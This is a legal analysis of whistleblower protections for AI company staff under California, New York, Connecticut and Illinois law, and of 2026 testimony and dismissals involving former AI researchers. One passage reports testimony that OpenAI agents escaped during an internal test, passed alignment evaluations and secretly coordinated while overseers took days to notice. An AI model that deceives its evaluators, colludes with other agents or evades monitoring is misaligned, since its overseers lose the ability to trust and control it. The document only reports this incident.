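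Suppose a company's framework promises that the safety team will finish its tests before every release. If managers release a model before the tests are finished, they have probably broken state law, and any employee can testify about it to a legislative committee. In 2025, an employee giving the same testimony might have been describing only a bad decision.

As with false statements to investors, this protection depends on how precise the company's promises are. SB 53 specifies which subjects a developer's framework must address but sets no standard for the tests.

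### New York's section 740

In 1983, New York's highest court refused to create a claim for wrongful dismissal and left the matter to the legislature, which passed section 740 the following year. The law was weak for decades. It required an actual breach of law, and the version in Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021) did not mention former employees or contractors. A much stronger version took effect in January 2022.

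The current text of *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, published by the New York State Senate, covers any practice that the worker reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of casualties. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law as covering significant harm to even one person, although an employer could argue that the danger must be to the public.

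Section 740 protects former employees and self-employed contractors who have no employees of their own. It applies to employers of any size.

Its definition of a public body is unusually broad. It includes Congress, every state legislature, "any elected local governmental body", courts and juries, government agencies, and the committees of all these bodies. The New York City Council is an elected local body, so it qualifies. So do individual members and employees of Congress, legislatures and councils, which means that a private conversation with a council member's aide can be a protected disclosure. (The arbitrator in Sarah Wynn-Williams's case thought that she could not have conversations of this kind.)

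Unlike a worker who testifies, a worker who discloses a danger to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix it. Exceptions apply if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, the worker reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or the supervisor already knows and will not act.

A worker does not have to tell a supervisor before testifying to a public body that is investigating the practice in question "by such employer". At a general hearing on AI, the company could argue that those last words exclude the testimony because the council was studying the whole industry rather than investigating this company's safety tests. The worker could answer that the testimony was still a disclosure to a public body, but would then need to have told a supervisor first or to fit one of the exceptions. It would therefore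 help anyone who plans to testify at such a hearing to keep a copy of an earlier warning to a manager.

A worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the employer acted willfully or maliciously. It can also order the worker to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

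Section 740 does not mention NDAs. It forbids an employer to "penalize" a worker for a protected disclosure, and a former employee could argue that a lawsuit over an NDA is a penalty. The employer would say that the law concerns jobs and careers, since its examples are dismissal, demotion, threats over immigration status and damage to a former employee's future employment.

The law's geographic reach may matter even more. State employment protections generally depend on where the employee works, so a researcher who works in San Francisco and flies to New York to testify will probably have to rely on California's laws.

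### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's law on frontier AI is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act protected whistleblowers, but a later amendment removed those provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul then proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that lawmakers won some changes but agreed to align most of the act with California's wording. They did not copy California's whistleblower chapter. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*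 (2026), gives workers no right to sue over breaches of the act but preserves their rights under existing laws, including section 740 of the New York Labor Law.

The omission does less damage because section 740 already protects more people and more kinds of warning than SB 53 does. The RAISE Act will also give workers more violations to report. It requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers to follow their published frameworks. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a repeat. An engineer who learns that the company missed the 72-hour deadline will be able to report it under section 740 without showing that the delay endangered anyone.

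### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut's law has been in force since 1 October 2026. Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a covered employee in nearly the same way as SB 53 and uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out models that evade human control.

The Connecticut act forbids a frontier developer to have a policy or contract that says managers may retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger. Few companies would write such a policy, and the act does not clearly forbid the retaliation itself. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. A witness may get more help from the state's general whistleblower law, section 31-51m, which protects an employee whom a public body asks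 to take part in a hearing or a court case.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely copies SB 53's whistleblower chapter and adds the state's emergency management agency to the recipients of whistleblower reports. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so employees will have fewer breaches to report in the first year.

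Illinois already had a better law for witnesses. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who disclose what they believe in good faith to be a "substantial and specific danger" to public officials during an investigation, in court, at an administrative hearing, or in "any other proceeding initiated by a public body". Testimony in a lawsuit brought by the state's Attorney General clearly qualifies. In a lawsuit between private parties, the employer could argue that "initiated by a public body" limits the whole list, so the testimony isn't protected.

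### Why California's chapter is so narrow

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed an early draft of the bill that protected all of a developer's employees, but only if the danger threatened more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The draft covered every kind of cyberattack, with or without a human in charge. The final law widened the protection by lowering the threshold to 50 people, but it covered far fewer employees.

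The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, argued that it should go beyond section 1102.5 because AI companies were almost unregulated, so their dangerous conduct might be legal. In older industries, they said, a safety hazard usually breaks some existing rule, so ordinary whistleblower law protects the person who reports it. The committee added that most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate AI models without help from insiders.

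This reasoning also applies to contractors, and a later draft included them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". These changes also cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Newsom had vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, the year before, so the drafters had good reason to compromise. But the compromise left contractors without protection, even though they often do the work that reveals a danger, such as attacking a model to find its flaws.

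The reasonable cause requirement already addresses the problem of mistaken reports to the Attorney General, because an employee with no sound basis for a warning has no protection. This weakens the argument for limiting the chapter to covered employees on the grounds that they are likely to understand the risks best and so should make fewer mistaken reports.

The high threshold also has a practical explanation. SB 53 uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk to decide what companies must assess and publish, and a lower threshold there would have increased their paperwork. But the whistleblower chapter has its own copy of the definition, so lawmakers could have set a lower threshold for whistleblowers alone. The main federal whistleblower bill has no such threshold.

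California's Supreme Court has required claims under the *Petermann* line of cases to rest on a policy in a constitution, statute or regulation. Luskin is therefore too optimistic in arguing that these cases already give AI employees in California significant rights without SB 53's thresholds. SB 53 might itself supply such a policy. A sales engineer dismissed for warning about a biological weapons risk could cite the legislature's finding that whistleblower protections are "key instruments to increase transparency". The company would answer that the legislature chose to protect only covered employees, and that a judge should not undo that choice.

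Even a protected report may achieve little. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5 is also trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the damages and publicity of a lawsuit are a stronger deterrent.

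### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and states continued to legislate. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

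A federal law overriding state AI rules would probably leave California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 in place, because both apply to every industry. California's AI workers could still lose a great deal. Without SB 53, they would have no special protection for reporting catastrophic risks, and there would be fewer legal violations to report under section 1102.5. New York workers would lose much less, because section 740 protects warnings about dangers that break no law.

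SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company working for the Defense Department might use this exception to enforce secrecy terms in the contract. Cities cannot easily add the missing protections, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The same testimony from three workers

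Suppose three people work on the same model for a large frontier developer. One is a safety researcher, another is a sales engineer who demonstrates the model to customers, and the third is a self-employed tester with no employees. Each volunteers to tell a state legislative committee that managers released the model before the safety team had finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. All three honestly believe the release was dangerous. The company then dismisses the two employees and ends the tester's contract.

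The first two columns assume that they work in California, and the last that they work in New York:

| Witness | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Section 1102.5 | New York section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Not protected: a legislature is not a listed recipient | Protected if the company's framework promised the tests, or the release appeared to break another law | Protected |
| Sales engineer | Not protected: also not a covered employee | Same as for the researcher | Protected if the belief was reasonable |
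| Self-employed tester | Not protected: not an employee | Not protected | Protected |

The California researcher could improve her position by reporting the danger to the Attorney General before the hearing. Section 1107.1 would protect that report even if the release was lawful. The company would then probably claim it had dismissed her only for the testimony, and she would need evidence that the report had contributed to its decision.

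In either state, the sales engineer would face harder questions about why he believed what he said. A judge might find his belief unreasonable if he had only heard a rumour, but he could have as good a claim as the researcher if he had read the company's framework and seen the test schedule.

The California tester might be better off if a staffing firm employed her, because she might then have a claim against both the firm and the AI company. Under Section 1102.5, some businesses that use a staffing firm's workers count as employers.

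If a lawyer in a private lawsuit had instead subpoenaed all three for depositions, section 1107.1 would still not help, and it is doubtful that section 1102.5 would protect even the two employees. Section 740 counts courts as public bodies, but a New York employer could argue that a deposition is not testimony "before" a court and that the judge is not investigating the company.

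## Former AI staff as sworn witnesses in 2026

Former AI staff testified about safety decisions in 2026, mainly at a federal trial in Oakland, California, and at New York City Council hearings. Most had already left the companies they discussed, so they worried more about being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement than about being fired.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. He wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay $150 billion for the benefit of OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The jury heard about safety decisions because Musk's lawyers argued that safety was part of the mission OpenAI had given up, but it did not have to decide whether OpenAI's models were safe.

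The most specific evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. On 6 May jurors watched her recorded deposition. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports her account of a conversation in which Sam Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

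That question came close to asking for communications protected by attorney-client privilege, which OpenAI, not Murati, had the right to waive. But her answer disclosed very little legal advice because, by her account, the lawyers had not given the clearance that Altman described. Asking her what the lawyers did say would have given OpenAI good grounds to object.

Murati also said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Other parts of her testimony helped him. Khaleej Times reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board dismissed him in November 2023, and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. A witness who answers every question usually says something that helps each side, which makes it harder for a company to claim that she testified out of revenge.

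Rosie Campbell testified in person the next day. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers had called her. She had worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and she left after learning in late 2024 that the company would disband the team. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

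Campbell also witnessed the early use of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft tried the model in its Bing search engine before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo had described this to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed it after the article appeared. Campbell could describe the same events with witness immunity, which Kokotajlo did not have when he spoke to a reporter.

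OpenAI's lawyer challenged Campbell's opinion about what the company should have done, but largely left her factual account alone and did not try to show that she was lying. In the exchange that The Mendocino Voice reported, the lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

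Jurors also saw parts of a video deposition by Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2018 until November 2023. She said the board had worried about Altman's resistance to oversight and about lies. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without properly informing the directors. Zilis now works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to question her neutrality.

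As a director, McCauley was in a different legal position from the two former employees. A director owes the organisation a duty of confidentiality even without an NDA, but a court can override that duty to obtain evidence, much as it can override an NDA. Witness immunity also covers directors. But most whistleblower statutes protect employees, so a nonprofit director removed by the other directors for speaking about safety would usually have no claim under them.

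Musk's lawyers used an expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to try to show that the safety evidence amounted to a breach of duty. One of them, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, who had to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. An ordinary witness in federal court, such as Campbell, is entitled to $40 a day and travel costs.

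### Compulsion, secrecy and the verdict

It is not clear from reports of the trial whether Murati, Campbell or McCauley testified under subpoena. None of them was a party to the case, so Musk's lawyers would have needed a subpoena to force them to attend. Lawyers often subpoena even willing witnesses in case they change their minds. Whether a former OpenAI employee was subpoenaed could matter, because California courts have sometimes let contract claims proceed over statements that someone made voluntarily in litigation.

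A recorded deposition spares a witness some of the strain of a trial but gives the witness less control over how the testimony is presented. The lawyers choose which segments the jury sees, subject to the judge's rulings. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 32, the other side can require them to include any other part that the jury should in fairness hear with those segments. Murati could not clarify an answer after hearing how Musk's lawyers used it.

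Protective orders are routine in lawsuits between technology companies, and they mostly govern what the parties exchange before trial. Evidence is much harder to keep secret once a jury hears it. In federal courts in the western states, a judge needs "compelling reasons" to seal trial evidence, and embarrassment to a company does not qualify. Reporters quoted Murati's answers the same day the jury heard them. A witness who gives a deposition under a protective order therefore cannot assume that the recording will stay private.

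Musk lost because the jury found later in May that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted that finding. No court therefore decided whether Altman had misled Murati about the safety board. Unlike most claims about AI companies' internal decisions, her account is sworn evidence that a lawyer had the chance to challenge, but it isn't a judicial finding.

### How the New York City Council used its subpoenas

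The Council held its hearing on 5 October as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members. It was the first since 2022. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

Speaker Julie Menin wrote to five companies in mid-September. Meta agreed to take part, and Google and Anthropic had declined by the 25 September deadline, Stan reported. Menin then authorised subpoenas for the four companies that had not agreed, for delivery from 9 a.m. on Monday 28 September. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday, and Anthropic agreed late that night. Only the subpoena to SpaceXAI went out on Monday, and it was the first the Council had issued under Menin, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026).

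The Council's power comes from section 29 of the city charter. The law firm Covington explains in *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities* (2026) that the Council and its committees may investigate matters relating to the city's "property, affairs, or government", or to the carrying out of laws relating to the city. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, the chair of a standing committee could sign a subpoena after a majority vote of the committee, and the Speaker could sign one for a select committee or a "legislative panel". A judge enforcing the subpoena may send a sheriff to bring the witness in.

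A company could have argued that the risk of human extinction is not a matter for city government. The Council had prepared for this argument by tying the investigation to cybersecurity, consumers, local businesses and possible legislation in its letter, and by formally considering ten bills at the hearing. A judge would probably have accepted that connection to city government, but it is less certain that the judge would have made a former researcher answer a question unrelated to New York.

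The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, requiring Musk or another representative to testify, but nobody came. Menin called this a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council would go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). About a week later, the company agreed to appear on 16 October.

That was a victory for the Council, but it meant no judge ruled on the subpoena. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) had pointed out that the mayor's administration could fight a subpoena and win, which would weaken later ones. An AI company could do the same. Enforcement can also take months. Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Petitioner’s Application* (2021), filed for Rochester's city council, shows that the council was still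 asking a judge in January 2021 to make La'Ron Singletary, the city's dismissed police chief, comply with a subpoena.

### Kokotajlo, Turner and Coxon

Press reports of the October hearing do not explain why the Council subpoenaed Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner but not Jacob Coxon, or mention NDAs as a reason. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that Coxon came at Menin's request and that Turner confirmed beforehand that he planned to attend. Reluctance therefore seems unlikely to explain Turner's subpoena. Kokotajlo and Turner may have wanted legal protection, or the Council may have had its own reasons.

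The subpoenas may have protected Kokotajlo and Turner less than it seemed. Both testified remotely, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, and a New York subpoena generally has no force against someone outside the state. Most states, including California, have a simple procedure for serving subpoenas from other states, but it covers orders from courts, not from city councils. If the two men were in California, a former employer could argue that they testified voluntarily because they were free to ignore the Council. They would answer that they had received a formal order and reasonably obeyed it. A witness who wants a subpoena's protection would do better to travel to New York and accept it there.

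The risk also depends on what the witness says. Kokotajlo's testimony was fairly safe in this respect, although his original confidentiality agreement with OpenAI still applied. His strongest example was the escape of OpenAI's agents during an internal test. He said that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" yet secretly coordinated with one another, and that OpenAI took days to notice (quoted in Gioino). An agreement to protect what he learned at work would not normally cover this incident, because it happened two years after he left and OpenAI had disclosed it.

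Turner gave a first-hand account of opposing a contract between Google and the Pentagon, which he said had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the pages to two senior policy executives, and by Turner's account Google signed the contract while the executives were still reviewing them.

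NDAs cover information like the internal handling of a defence contract. But Turner had already told this story in a July essay, which no subpoena required. If Google wanted to sue, the essay would be an easier target than the testimony, because a subpoena in October cannot excuse a disclosure in July. Jeffrey Wigand had the same problem with his television interview. But Google could hardly claim that the testimony caused much new harm when anyone could already read the essay.

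Coxon had no subpoena and spoke mostly in general terms. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, that "people do not check it that carefully anymore", and that at the end of his time at Anthropic he had been working to "automate" himself. Anthropic might consider the first two statements confidential, but he named no product, customer or unpublished test result. He had also worked at OpenAI, so neither company could easily show that a particular remark was about its own practices. Speaking this generally can greatly reduce a voluntary witness's risk, but it also makes the testimony harder to check.

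None of the three is known to have faced a lawsuit over the hearing.

### What the companies' representatives had to know

Anthropic's chosen witness was Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies chose policy staff. Menin asked each witness to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the figure was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

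Dwyer's answer was reasonable enough as a statement of values, but Menin's question was a poor use of an oath, because nobody could prosecute a witness for perjury over an honest guess about a catastrophe. A better question would have been "Did your company release any model this year before its safety team had finished testing?" It has a true answer, and a witness who lied would risk prosecution.

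On 16 October, the Committee on Technology heard from Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager in government affairs sent by SpaceXAI, and Devin Kim, a former engineer who says the company fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its chatbot, Grok. Kim said that only three of about 200 technical staff had worked on safety training in his time there. BKReader reported that Castillo Madrid testified she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations. Yet Kim had sued the company in June, and several outlets covered the case, including Claims Journal in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

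In a federal lawsuit, Rule 30(b)(6) makes it harder for a company to avoid a subject. A lawyer can list the topics for a deposition, and the company must prepare a representative to give all the information reasonably available to it on those topics. If Kim's lawyer listed his dismissal, "I was unaware of it" would not be an acceptable answer. A council could similarly list its topics in the subpoena and call the company back if the witness arrives unprepared, though New York law does not clearly give it the sanctions available in federal court.

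Kim testified while he had a lawsuit pending, a risk that the other former employees did not take. SpaceXAI can compare his sworn testimony to the Council with any he gives in the lawsuit. If he tells a jury that five people worked on safety training, the company's lawyers can read the jury what he told the Council.

### The offer of confidentiality

Menin had also invited current and former staff to give the Council information confidentially. For someone still working at an AI company, this was probably the more realistic option. New York's section 740 can protect a private conversation with the Council's staff. If the worker is reporting a suspected violation of the law, the federal trade-secret immunity fits such a conversation better than a televised hearing.

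The Council cannot promise complete secrecy. New York's Freedom of Information Law covers city councils. It has exceptions, including for personal privacy and trade secrets, but the Council would have to justify using them if challenged in court. A company that sued over a leak could demand the Council's records as evidence. A manager could also identify the worker from a detail in the worker's account that only three people knew.

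One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that an AI company pays after they report a violation. "They deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard," she said in a statement that Chen quotes. A reward does less for most workers than protection would, because an employer can dismiss them within hours, while a reward depends on a violation, an investigation and a successful case, which could take years.

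### Choosing between a court and a council

| | Federal trial | Public Council hearing | Confidential talk with Council staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subjects? | Lawyers for both sides; the questions must relate to the claims | Council members, within the scope of the inquiry | The worker and the staff |
| Who tests the answers? | The opposing lawyer | Council members, usually in short turns | Staff, if they look for other evidence |
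| Who decides disputes about secrets? | A judge, often in advance | The chair at first; a judge only if the Council seeks an order | Nobody, so the worker needs advice beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Most of what the jury hears | Everything, usually on video | Nothing at first |
| How strong is the protection from a lawsuit? | Strongest, especially under subpoena | Less certain, especially for a volunteer | Weak against a claim for breach of an NDA |
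| Is there protection at work? | It varies by state; *Petermann* helps in California | Section 740 helps those who work in New York | Section 740 again, usually after a warning to a supervisor |

The trial produced better evidence about a single decision than the Council did. Musk's lawyers had documents and months to prepare, and could ask Murati about one statement by one person. OpenAI had the right to challenge her. Google had no lawyer questioning Turner at the Council, so his account of the Pentagon contract went largely untested. This made testifying easier for him but gives the public less reason to rely on what he said.

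The Council could ask about matters that no lawsuit would have covered. Campbell and Murati testified about safety only because a billionaire with a competing company had sued over a charity's mission. In most lawsuits, the court would have excluded Coxon's views on extinction as irrelevant, but a legislature deciding whether to regulate an industry needs such opinions, along with facts about conduct that is still legal.

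A subpoena to a deposition is usually the safest way for a current employee to speak, if they have a choice. The employee must answer, a judge can protect real secrets, and the opposing lawyer's presence makes it hard to claim later that the company had no chance to respond. But the employee cannot start a lawsuit just to testify in it, and a council or legislature may be the only body asking for testimony.

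### Cases that may call more staff

Several state attorneys general are suing OpenAI, and both they and private plaintiffs will need people who know how the company tested its models. Matthew and Maria Raine, for example, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the company cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to release the model sooner. Both sides would struggle to argue that claim without evidence from the people who ran the tests.

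Many of those witnesses are likely to testify on video, as Murati did, because a state court's trial subpoena can rarely compel people in other states to attend. Opposing lawyers can also contact former staff more easily than current staff. Professional rules bar a lawyer from contacting some of an opposing company's current employees about the case without its lawyers' consent, especially managers and people whose own conduct is in dispute. In California and most other states, those rules do not cover former employees.

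Investigators could call staff even sooner. Besides the California attorney general's inquiry into OpenAI, Duball mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers. Both authorities can compel sworn testimony, normally in private, before they file a lawsuit. A researcher might therefore first testify in a government office, with no judge present and only their own lawyer to object.

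No judge is publicly known to have ruled in these cases on whether an AI company's NDA can limit what a former employee says under oath. *Baker v. General Motors* and the cases on public policy suggest that an NDA could not keep the testimony out. Disputes are more likely over privilege, because AI companies involve lawyers in release decisions, and over which parts of a safety test qualify as trade secrets. Kim's lawsuit raises a different issue because he has to prove why he lost his job.

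## Dismissals of AI safety staff in 2026 and how retaliation is proved

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for raising a safety concern. They usually cite poor performance, misconduct or a leak, so the main question is the employer's motive, and the result can depend on which side has to prove it. California's rule on who must prove motive favours workers more than most. It could decide Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and any claims that follow two sets of dismissals at OpenAI in 2026.

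### Two tests of an employer's motive

The older test comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision about race discrimination. The worker first shows facts that suggest retaliation, such as a dismissal soon after a complaint. The employer only has to offer a lawful reason. The worker must then prove that this reason was a pretext, a false excuse that hides the real one.

Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code sets a different test for claims under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. It has two steps:

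1. The worker shows that a protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

Clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable, which is a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". SB 53, California's frontier AI law, uses the same two steps, and Sarbanes-Oxley does too in substance, as *Murray v. UBS* confirmed.

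Some judges kept using the older test for section 1102.5 until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson looked after products for the paint maker PPG in a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the stores would sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing missed performance targets, and a federal judge rejected his claim without a trial because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext.

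California's Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge had used the wrong test. Under section 1102.6, a worker can win even if the employer's reason was genuine, as long as retaliation also played a part and the employer cannot prove that it would have taken the same action for the genuine reason alone.

Employers can still meet the higher standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court ruled for the county without a trial because the evidence of the worker's insubordination was so strong.

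### When the employer cites a breach of confidentiality

Suppose a safety researcher tells her managers that a release broke the law. A month later, the company discovers that she sent an unpublished test result to an outside evaluator and dismisses her for it. The older legal test is very hard for her to meet, because she has to show that, although she did send the result, this was not the real reason the company dismissed her.

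Under section 1102.6, she needs evidence that her report contributed to her dismissal, such as a manager's message complaining about her objections to the launch. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed a colleague who had made the same disclosure to the evaluator but had never reported anything. That would be hard to prove if two other researchers had sent the evaluator similar results and received only a warning.

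Whether the law protects a disclosure also depends on who receives it. If the researcher had sent the result to California's Attorney General as evidence of lawbreaking, the company could not simply call her report a leak and cite that as an independent reason for dismissing her. It might still have an argument if the result was a trade secret, because section 1102.5 makes an exception for trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not protect a disclosure to a private evaluator, so a company can cite that disclosure as its independent reason.

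A company may also discover a breach only after it dismisses the worker, for example by searching a returned laptop. That breach cannot have been the reason for the dismissal. Under *Salas v. Sierra Chemical* (2014), such a discovery generally reduces what the worker can recover but does not defeat the claim.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires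 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said the next day that "a thorough investigation" found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared.

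Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

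The dismissals reportedly followed a check of the researchers' personal phones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

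Both accounts could be true. A policy on *handling* sensitive information might forbid staff to discuss work in a private app that deletes the record, even if nothing confidential leaves the company. OpenAI would then have a real breach to cite, but it would also have to show that it dismisses people for that breach alone. Evidence that other staff used disappearing messages without punishment would greatly help the researchers. The missing messages could hurt either side. OpenAI may suggest that the researchers were hiding something, and the researchers cannot produce the messages to show they were harmless.

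Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding access to workers' personal messages, but it allows them to request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. It is not publicly known whether the three handed over their phones willingly or what OpenAI told them beforehand.

### Were the researchers' disclosures protected?

The burden of proof helps the researchers only if they made a protected disclosure. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt were neither testimony nor reports to the government, so section 1102.5 and SB 53 do not directly cover those conversations. OpenAI's invitation to METR is good evidence that Korbak had permission to speak, but METR is a nonprofit, so speaking to it was still not a report to a public body.

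Anything they said *inside* OpenAI is more promising. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Assuming that they worked in California, they could make two arguments:

- **SB 53.** Safety researchers at OpenAI are very likely to be covered employees. If they told a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the law protected that report even if OpenAI had broken no law.
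- **Section 1102.5.** If they told a manager that OpenAI was breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, they reported a suspected violation of state law.

OpenAI could reply that being outspoken is not the same as reporting a particular danger or violation. General arguments about the company's priorities would probably not qualify as such a report. The researchers wrote their October letter after they were dismissed, so it cannot have been the reason for their dismissal. If they had sent the same concerns to the same committees in August, they would have had a dated record of what they reported and to whom.

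Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from dismissing someone because it believes the person *may* disclose a violation to the government. California's Attorney General served his subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, the same week as the dismissals, and Korbak had dealt with METR over the Hugging Face incident. A lawyer for the researchers would ask whether managers had discussed what Korbak might tell investigators. Nothing made public so far shows that they did, and OpenAI may have begun its own investigation well before the subpoena arrived.

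### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI is not publicly known to have replied.

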